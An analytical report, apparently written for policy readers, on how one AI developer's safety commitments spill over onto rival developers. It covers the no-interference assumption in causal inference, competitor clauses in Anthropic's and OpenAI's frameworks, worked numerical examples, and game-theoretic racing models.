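# Measuring how one AI developer's safety commitments affect its rivals

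## The no-interference assumption and what AI developers commit to

A *developer* is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. Developers publish *commitments*, which are statements of what they will do to keep those models from causing serious harm. A developer's *practice* is what it actually does, whether or not it has committed to it. To find out whether a practice reduces harm, an evaluator will usually compare developers that adopted it with developers that did not. That comparison relies on an assumption that statisticians call no interference, which is that one developer's adoption of a practice does not change the outcomes of the others. The assumption is doubtful here because developers read each other's policies and compete for the same customers. When it fails, the comparison can be badly wrong. The comparison also doesn't measure how the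 adopter's decision affected its rivals, which is worth knowing for its own sake.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Many of these commitments appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards a developer requires. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year.

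In a typical framework, the developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, named the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests its new models for that capability, trying to draw out the most that each model can do. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must guard the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy) and limit what users can get the model to do. Some frameworks also commit the developer to stop deploying or developing the model until the safeguards are ready.

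METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted how many of the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
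| Tests that draw out a model's full capability | 7 |
| Set timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |

The twelve frameworks belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Sixteen companies promised one by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published a framework, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

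California's Senate Bill 53 now requires each "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the term covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law leaves much of the framework's content to the developer, which must describe how it sets its own thresholds. Voluntary policies still exist alongside the legally required ones. Anthropic (2026) still called its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework when it released version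 3.0 in February, and it had already published a separate compliance document to meet its statutory duties.

Because lawmakers have built on these documents, it matters whether they work. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a survey of the science by independent experts, judged it "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms". Part of the difficulty is how the frameworks are written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the developer had kept them. A developer that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score only 54%, which is three times the median.

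Another difficulty is that developers may not do what they commit to. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model, drawing on the group's tracking of changes to and violations of company policies. The Future of Life Institute likewise calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice, pointing to Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI in particular. An evaluator therefore has to establish what a developer did before measuring how much good that did. That measurement requires an outcome to count, which for now will be *incidents*, meaning harmful or near-harmful events involving a developer's models or systems.

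### Potential outcomes and SUTVA

Suppose a developer adopts a framework and has six incidents in the following year. The framework reduced incidents if the same developer would have had more than six that year without it. Statisticians call the two counts *potential outcomes* and write them as Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The causal effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). The idea goes back to agricultural field trials. Splawa-Neyman (1923), in *Essay on Principles. Section 9*, imagined a table of yields with a row for each plot of land and a column for each variety of crop. A farmer sows only one variety on each plot, so the other yields in that plot's row remain unknown.

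Nobody can observe a developer both with and without the framework in the same year, so the evaluator estimates the missing outcome, most often from developers that did not adopt the framework. The validity of this estimate depends partly on whether the two groups were alike to begin with. It also depends on an assumption implicit in writing Y(1) and Y(0), that a developer has exactly one outcome with the treatment and exactly one without.

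Donald Rubin named that supposition the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. His 1980 wording assumes that there is no interference between units and that there are no hidden versions of the treatment. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort, 2025) quotes it in full. For the part about interference, Rubin cited page 19 of Cox's *Planning of Experiments* (1958), which requires that the observation on one unit not depend on which treatments the other units receive.

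**Hidden versions.** *Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) explains this part with a cycling example. A researcher assigns people to ride 30 miles a week and records who loses weight, without knowing that some rides are on hills and others on the flat. A given person might lose weight from one and not the other, so the effect of cycling on that person has no single value and depends on which kind of ride they got.

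"Adopted a frontier safety framework" is a treatment of this sort. By METR's count, four of the twelve frameworks in December 2025 had no conditions for halting development, and three had no capability thresholds. A single developer's framework can also change while keeping its name. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. The biggest change came with v3.0. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, moved some demanding security standards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and began publishing regular reports on overall risk. An evaluator who codes Anthropic as "has a framework" in both 2025 and 2026 merges two different treatments.

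Rubin's 1986 restatement of the assumption, which *Regression and Causality* (2020) reproduces, also requires that a unit's outcome under a treatment be the same however the unit came to receive it. This condition is hard for frameworks to meet, since a developer that writes one because its staff believe in it may follow it differently from a developer that writes one because California requires it.

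The usual remedy is to define the treatment more narrowly, for example by separating hilly rides from flat rides, or by replacing "has a framework" with "published conditions for halting deployment". Schwartz and colleagues point out that an evaluator then learns less from the treatment about anything else. This drawback is serious with a dozen developers, because their frameworks differ in so many details that a sufficiently exact definition leaves one adopter per treatment.

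Interference occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Vaccination is the standard example, because it can stop a person from infecting an unvaccinated neighbour. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran, 2014) reports that the United Kingdom introduced a vaccine against meningococcal C disease in late 1999 and reached about 75% of children and adolescents. Among those who stayed unvaccinated, the yearly rate of disease fell from 4.08 to 1.36 per 100,000, a drop of 67%. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but a researcher who used the unvaccinated to estimate what would have happened without the vaccine would probably have missed much of its effect.

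There is good reason to expect something similar among AI developers, though the influence could strengthen or weaken rivals' commitments. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing a framework, and Williams and Freund write that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. They also worry that rivals will use the weaker promises in v3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own, though they present this as a forecast. The text of Anthropic's policy is firmer evidence. Under v3.0, the company commits to making a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards when it has strong evidence that they work better and can match them at similar cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". If Anthropic follows its policy, its practice depends on what rivals do, so the no-interference assumption is false for at least one developer.

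Dropping the no-interference assumption greatly increases the number of potential outcomes. Under the assumption, twelve developers and a treatment that is either present or absent give 24 potential outcomes, two for each developer. Without it, each developer's outcome may depend on which developers adopted the treatment, so N developers have 2^N potential outcomes each (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025, *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*). For twelve developers, that is 4,096 each and 49,152 in total, of which the evaluator observes twelve.

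### An example with two developers

An example with two developers is enough to show the problem. A and B each have 10 incidents a year, and would continue to if neither changed anything. A adopts a new safety practice, and its incidents fall to 6. A's count does not depend on how B reacts. Because incident counts drift for many reasons, the evaluator subtracts the change at B from the change at A instead of relying on A's record alone.

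In one scenario, B copies the practice somewhat less thoroughly than A and falls to 7. In the other, B sees A's caution as a chance to get ahead, cuts its own testing, and rises to 12.

| | B copies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A's incidents | 10 → 6 | 10 → 6 |
| B's incidents | 10 → 7 | 10 → 12 |
| Change at A minus change at B | −4 − (−3) = **−1** | −4 − (+2) = **−6** |
| True effect on A | −4 | −4 |
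| Change across both developers | −7 | −2 |

The comparison is wrong in both cases, and it makes the practice look six times as effective in the case where it helped the industry less. A regulator choosing between practices on this evidence would tend to favour those that provoke rivals over those that rivals imitate.

The evaluator has calculated the effect on A minus the effect on B. Sobel derived the general result in 2006 for Moving to Opportunity, an experiment in which the US housing department randomly offered families in poor neighbourhoods help to move out. Participants often knew one another, and a family's departure could leave those who stayed with less support. As VanderWeele and colleagues report, Sobel showed that the usual comparison gives the average effect of a voucher on those who received one, minus the average effect of their departures on everyone else. Random assignment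 did not prevent this. He also noted that both effects could be harmful while the difference came out positive. With incidents, both effects can be beneficial while the difference suggests harm. If B had copied A so well that its incidents fell to 5, the comparison would give −4 − (−5) = +1, and a practice that prevented nine incidents would appear to have caused one.

B is needed to account for changes that A did not cause, so looking only at A can also give the wrong answer. Suppose better hacking tools would have added two incidents at each developer that year whatever anyone did. A then goes from 10 to 8, and a copying B goes from 10 to 9. Looking only at A gives an effect of −2, and comparing A with B still gives −1, but the true effect is −4. B's count can't isolate the two extra incidents because it also includes the effect of B's response to A.

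The evaluator also cannot always tell that B has responded. If B announces that it is adopting the practice, no one will still classify it as a non-adopter. But B may change its practice without announcing a commitment, either by copying A's tests or by dropping some of its own. The public record would then show A as an adopter and B as having done nothing.

Interference does not always bias a comparison. *Causal Identification under Interference* (Owusu and Avila Márquez, 2026) examines four common research designs, including the comparison of changes used above. In each, the standard formula gives an average effect of a unit's own treatment plus a bias. Each term of that bias is the effect of other units' treatments multiplied by the difference in how those treatments are distributed around the two groups being compared. If treated and untreated units face the same mix of treatments among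 their neighbours, the bias is zero however strong the interference is.

They tested this on simulated data modelled on a study of temporary-agency jobs in Tuscany, where agency workers and others compete for the same vacancies. The true effect of an agency job on the chance of later holding a permanent contract was 0.18. When workers took agency jobs independently of each other, given their recorded characteristics, the bias was zero. When all the workers in a ZIP code took agency jobs together, the bias was 0.012. When a strong regional shock pushed many workers into agency jobs at once, it was 0.158, nearly as large as the true effect.

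AI developers look much more like the workers under the regional shock. They signed the same commitments at the same summit, the largest are subject to the same California law, and they borrow from each other's drafts. Owusu and Avila Márquez list common shocks and peer effects in adoption among the circumstances in which their condition fails. The small number of developers makes the problem worse. If one developer out of twelve adopts a practice, each of the eleven non-adopters has an adopter among its rivals but the adopter has none, so the two groups cannot be facing the same surroundings.

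No single figure from such a comparison can represent the effect of the practice. In the example, the effect is −4 for A and either −3 or +2 for B, and a regulator deciding whether to encourage the practice would want to know both. The evaluator has to estimate the effect on the adopter and the effect on everyone else separately.

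## How one developer's safety practice reaches its rivals

An evaluator who wants to estimate an adopter's effect on its rivals has to know what to look for and when. A rival that copies a published safeguard may do so within months and describe it in public, while one that takes up a practice because not having it keeps driving recruits away may leave no public record. One developer's practice could reach another through at least eight channels. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

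| Channel | Likely effect on rivals | Likely delay | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor clauses | Stronger or weaker safeguards, depending on the clause | Months | Risk reports, announcements of changed requirements |
| Precedent | Stronger or weaker commitments | Months | Revised policies and the stated reasons for revising them |
| Recruits, customers and reputation | Mostly stronger practices | Months | Records of declined offers and lost contracts |
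| Competitive pressure | Shorter testing, occasionally longer | Weeks | Release dates, time spent on testing |
| Published methods | Stronger safeguards | Months or longer | Similar safeguards, shared wording |
| Shared evaluators | Better testing, more recorded incidents | One round of assessment | The same tests at several developers |
| Laws | Usually stronger commitments | Two years or more | Statutes, compliance documents |
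| Displaced misuse | More incidents with no change in practice | Days | Attempted misuse of weakly protected models |

### Competitor clauses

The easiest channel to document is the *competitor clause*, a passage in a developer's written policy that makes its safeguards depend on what rivals do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has three of these clauses in Appendix A.

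| Scenario | What Anthropic commits to do | Would it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
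| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It would also consider the threshold reached if AI capabilities were improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automated research was plausibly responsible for much of the speedup.

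The two scenarios that involve such models may no longer be hypothetical. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Appendix A covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so whether either scenario applies depends on how soon Anthropic develops those models and on what it knows about its rivals.

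None of the three scenarios covers a rival that has an equally capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the appendix, but it does not commit to it. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little to that risk, it has to compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' in a risk report.

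Anthropic's safeguards have depended on its rivals since the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Williams and Freund, the company allowed itself in 2023 to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. The second version set a much weaker condition, under which Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on v3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

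Williams and Freund explain that before v3.0, Anthropic promised a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not match it. Anthropic now promises a lower level and will raise it if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, which it expects to happen often. It would then have stayed at the high level under the old rule, but now stays at the lower one because every scenario requires clear or strong evidence. A rival that improves its safeguards without telling anyone therefore gives Anthropic no reason to follow. An evaluator studying this channel should count safeguards that outsiders can check, and treat private ones separately.

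OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers the case that Anthropic's appendix leaves out, in which a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area of risk. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Both the framework and the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), use the neutral word "adjust", but the promise to remain more protective than a poorly protected rival would have little point unless OpenAI was allowing itself to lower its safeguards.

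The clause may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming. OpenAI was still applying the framework to its Astra model on 1 September, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. An evaluator therefore needs the wording in force during the period under study. They would also have to check the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the other developers for similar clauses before deciding whose safeguards depend on whose.

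A competitor clause makes a developer's treatment a function of its rivals' treatments. If S_i is the strength of developer i's safeguards, then

S_i = f_i(S_−i, E_i)

where S_−i stands for the safeguards of all its rivals, and E_i for what developer i knows about them and what it would cost to match them. The clause, together with the developer's own plans, determines the function f_i.

One developer can therefore affect another through a third. Suppose an evaluator scores safeguards from 0 to 10. Developer P plans to stay at 6 but will match any rival that does better at similar cost, as in the last of Anthropic's scenarios. Developer Q requires 8 but may go lower if a rival releases a comparable model with weak safeguards, as in OpenAI's clause. At first Q is at 8 and P matches it. Then developer R releases a comparable model with safeguards at 4, and Q drops to 5, which is still above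 R. P now has no rival above 6 to match, so it returns to 6. R's release has weakened P's safeguards, although P's clause has no provision for weak rivals. The real clauses leave more discretion. Q would have to judge that overall risk had not risen, and P might keep safeguards it had already built. But an evaluator who looked only for direct responses to R would miss the effect on P.

These clauses are good evidence of what two companies intend, but not of what they do. A clause's effect is easier to see in the public record when it weakens safeguards than when it strengthens them. OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it had lowered its requirements. Anthropic reports noteworthy changes to its safeguards every three to six months, but it doesn't have to say which rival prompted an improvement.

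### Anthropic's February 2026 revision as a precedent

Developers can also follow each other's policies even when no clause requires it. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its policy that it hoped to provide a "prototype for other companies". Rivals can copy changes that weaken or strengthen the prototype, so Anthropic's reasons for the February 2026 revision matter to other developers too.

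Anthropic presents the revision as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party has reason not to do alone what would benefit everyone if all did it. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on several developers. If one paused to improve its safeguards while the others went on training and deploying models without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore declined to commit alone to what it now only recommends for the whole industry.

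When it released v3.0, Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case to make to other companies and governments. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that a security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

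The collective-action argument depends on the size and direction of a spillover effect. A pause by one developer could reduce the total risk if rivals or governments responded by becoming more careful. If rivals carried on as before, the pause would mostly change which developer led. Anthropic expects something like the second outcome but doesn't quantify either. It also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy in anticipation. An evaluator who searched for careless behaviour by a rival just before February 2026 might find none and wrongly conclude that rivals had no influence on the policy change.

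Williams and Freund, who published their assessment with the research organisation GovAI, were at first negative about the revision but became more positive. They agree that the collective action problem is real. In their view, Anthropic had three options for safeguards it could not implement. It could keep its promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the risks, which they prefer. They also report Anthropic's concern that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

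Their remaining worries are mostly about how others would react. An actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and it might have moved others to act. They doubt that a report that called the risk unacceptable but still justified deployment would have the same effect. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes its own argument.

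Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reads the policy as a statement that Anthropic will keep pace in the race even when a release would be unsafe, and that it commits to safety only when it is in the lead. This overstates v3.4, in which Anthropic promises to maintain its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and to hold back highly capable models until its protections match those of careful competitors. But the criticism is right about careless competitors, because nothing in the policy obliges Anthropic to wait if one of them is close behind.

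Rivals can thus read the revision as candour about a real constraint or as permission to weaken their own policies. An evaluator would expect rivals that took it as candour to keep their safeguards and perhaps start publishing risk reports and safety roadmaps like Anthropic's, and those that took it as permission to drop their own promises to pause, point to Anthropic, and publish nothing extra. A reference to Anthropic wouldn't prove much by itself, because a developer that had already decided to weaken its policy would also have reason to cite the revision. The revision affected a rival's decision only if that rival would otherwise have kept its promise.

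### Recruits, customers and reputation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

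On this account, the practice spreads without a regulator or an agreement with Anthropic, because rivals learn that lacking it puts them at a disadvantage. Amodei thinks the mechanism works best for the leading company, which can put more pressure on the others to raise their standards. He admits that this creates a tension, since a developer that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Amodei is an interested party because he is defending the strategy on which he helped to found Anthropic. He also published the essay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In his account of the recruits, he doesn't name a practice, rival or date that anyone could check. A company can also become much more interested in a practice without adopting it. Because he asked the recruits to pass on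 the message, rivals probably heard about these practices more often than they would have otherwise. The effect is therefore due partly to Anthropic's lobbying and not only to the practice itself.

Still, he is well placed to see the mechanism at work, and the claim can be tested. An evaluator with access to rivals' recruitment records could check whether companies that lost several candidates over a practice adopted it sooner than companies that lost none. Without those records, the evaluator would have to rely on interviews with recruits and former staff.

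Hiring might also weaken rivals' practices. If the people who care most about safety testing go to the developer that does it best, fewer remain at rivals to argue for it. This would offset some of the effect Amodei describes, and it would be harder to notice because rivals would not announce it.

### Competitive pressure

Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. Safeguards take time and money, so a developer that adopts more of them may give its rivals a chance to get ahead.

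A recent delay at Anthropic gives an idea of the size of that opening. According to Lotz, the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. The main reasons were to secure the model's weights and to improve its work on alignment, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month gap.

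It is less clear how a rival would respond. A rival that is slightly behind may shorten its testing to try to catch up, while one that is slightly ahead may feel less hurried and test for longer. Rivals' timing would depend on when they found out about the delay. Amodei made it public on 30 November 2026, so an evaluator could look for changes in rivals' schedules from then on, and again when the model arrives later than rivals had expected. Release dates are public, but developers often don't disclose how long they spend on testing.

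Fear of losing ground also limits how far a developer will go alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company would accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its staff and systems), but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic had delayed a model and promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier in research on making future models more capable. It took both steps without its rivals, so it seems willing to go somewhat further alone than Mowshowitz inferred.

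### Published methods and shared evaluators

A developer that publishes how a safeguard works makes it easier for others to adopt. Anthropic built classifiers to meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks. These programs check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, and it counts this among the successes of its policy. The order of events fits that account, but the other companies faced the same threat and might have built classifiers anyway.

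Publishing a safeguard can also make a competitor clause apply. Anthropic promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard only if doing so would cost it about the same as the competitor or less, and a published method lowers Anthropic's cost. A rival that wants Anthropic to follow it therefore has reason to publish the details.

Developers limit what they share, because some information about safety would also help rivals build more capable models. METR recently assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zinner reports that METR could not publish some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

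Comparing the wording of developers' safety frameworks can give a misleading picture of who copied whom. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a model policy for an imaginary developer, released into the public domain so that anyone can reuse it. METR based it mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and partly on common elements of existing developers' policies. If two developers use the same sentence, one may have copied the other, or both may have taken it from METR. METR may have taken the idea from Anthropic or from the European code. Dated drafts could help to trace where the wording came from.

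METR also links developers by examining more than one. In November 2026 it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based on extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Eleven days later OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of its first four embedded assessors, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

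Evaluators can hardly avoid learning from one developer which questions to ask the next one, which data to request and which arguments to distrust. METR, which has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, could apply such lessons without passing on either company's secrets. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, and OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These lessons should improve testing at the second developer, but they could also make that developer look worse. If METR learned at one company how to detect a certain kind of failure and then found it at another, the second company's count of incidents would rise even though its models had not changed. If an evaluator saw the same test first at one developer and then at the other, that would be some evidence that practices spread this way, though the overlap in evaluators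 alone doesn't establish it.

### Laws that follow a leader's policy

A voluntary policy can eventually become compulsory for rivals. Legislators find it easier to require something that a large company already does. Anthropic says that the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped inform California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act. Williams and Freund, who have less reason to favor the company, also describe developers' frameworks as a foundation for these rules.

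This takes a long time. The California law took effect more than two years after Anthropic published its first policy, and by then many rivals had made their own commitments. An evaluator can trace an idea from Anthropic's policy into the text of a law, but it is much harder to say what California would have passed without that policy. The law also makes later comparisons harder because it began to apply to every large developer, including Anthropic, on the same day. None of them can now be used to estimate what would have happened without the law.

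A leader's influence on the law could also reduce what its rivals have to do. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had written. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates argued the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company said it would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the bill on which Anthropic had modelled it. Because the draft would have overridden so much state law, Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. By the end of November, Lotz reports, Amodei was arguing that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. If Congress had passed the leaked draft, an evaluator would have had to count any loosening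 of state requirements as part of Anthropic's effect on its rivals.

### Displaced misuse

A rival can also have more incidents without changing its practice. Someone who can't get help with something harmful from a well-protected model may try a less protected one, so better safeguards at one developer could move some misuse to others, possibly within days.

OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its framework, arguing that if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, this would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk. When the company's safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk that other developers' models already pose. It is plausible that people could switch to a rival's model, but this reasoning doesn't show how many actually do.

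To measure switching, a developer could look for a rise in the kind of misuse that a competitor had just begun to block. If other kinds of misuse also rose, user growth or better detection would be the more likely explanation.

Even modest switching would distort a comparison between developers. Suppose new safeguards prevent 10 incidents at developer A. Four of the people A turned away try developer B, and three succeed. A's incidents fall by 10 and B's rise by 3, so the industry has 7 fewer. An evaluator who subtracted B's change from A's would get a reduction of 13, an overstatement like the one in the earlier example where B raced. If B were missing from the data, perhaps because it publishes nothing about misuse, the evaluator would find a reduction of 10, wrongly counting the 3 incidents that moved to B as prevented.

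## Whether rivals match a safety practice or undercut it: models and an experiment

Several of these channels can operate at once, some making rivals safer and others less safe. An evaluator mostly wants to know whether rivals become more or less careful, on net, when one developer becomes more careful.

### The response slope

Suppose that each of two developers has a safety level, such as the number of weeks it spends testing a model before release, and that it adjusts this level in proportion to its rival's:

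S_A = a_A + b × S_B

S_B = a_B + b × S_A

Here a_A and a_B stand for everything that affects each developer's safety level other than its rival. The *response slope*, b, is how much one developer's level changes when the other's rises by one unit. Rivals match each other if b is positive, undercut each other if it is negative, and ignore each other if it is zero.

Now A adopts a practice that adds one unit to a_A. A rises by 1, B responds by moving b, A responds to B by moving b², and so on. If b lies between −1 and 1, each response is smaller than the last, and the changes add up to 1/(1 − b²) for A and b/(1 − b²) for B.

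| | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change at A | +1.33 | +1.33 |
| Change at B | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| Change across both developers | +2.00 | +0.67 |
| Change at A minus change at B | +0.67 | +2.00 |

A ends up 1.33 units higher whether B matches or undercuts it, because A goes further either to keep up with B or to compensate for B's cuts. We therefore can't tell from A's record alone which way B responded. As in the earlier example with incidents, subtracting B's change from A's makes the practice look more effective when B undercuts.

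With more developers, an evaluator could more easily miss the response. If twelve developers each respond to the average of the other eleven and b is 0.5, A's practice still adds 2.00 units across the industry. The eleven rivals together rise by almost as much as A does, but each rises by only 0.09 units.

Pressure from customers and recruits would make b positive, while the chance to overtake a slower rival would make it negative. A developer may also take more risks if it thinks its rival's caution has made a disaster less likely. The slope may also depend on whether the rival does better or worse. For example, a competitor clause like Anthropic's applies only when a rival does better.

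*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) offers some support for the point about customers. In its model, companies build products on a provider's AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model. Competition among these companies generally leads to more investment in safety. But these companies are the provider's customers, so the result doesn't show how one AI developer responds to another.

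### Racing and pacing

Other economists have modelled the developers themselves, deriving each one's responses from what it stands to gain and lose. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early example, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each with a reason to skimp on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can see another's restraint and respond to it.

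*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who respond to each other continuously. At every moment, each developer chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing.

A disaster can happen only when the more capable developer is above the threshold, and the risk tends to grow with how far above it that developer is. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Until then, a developer's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

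Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither developer would gain by changing only its own. Under the racing plan, both developers always go at full speed. Under the pacing plan, a developer that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Once they are level, they advance only as fast as the safety threshold does, unless they are so far above it that waiting isn't worthwhile.

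Which plans are equilibria depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant level of risk that would harm the developers as much as the changing risk of a race that starts at the threshold.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The cutoffs follow from what a developer loses by slowing down. If both developers slow from full speed to g, each benefits less from its own capability growth but suffers less from its rival's. The net loss is (1 − g)(α − β), and slowing down is worthwhile only if the risk it avoids is at least that large. A developer that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Between the cutoffs, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival does too.

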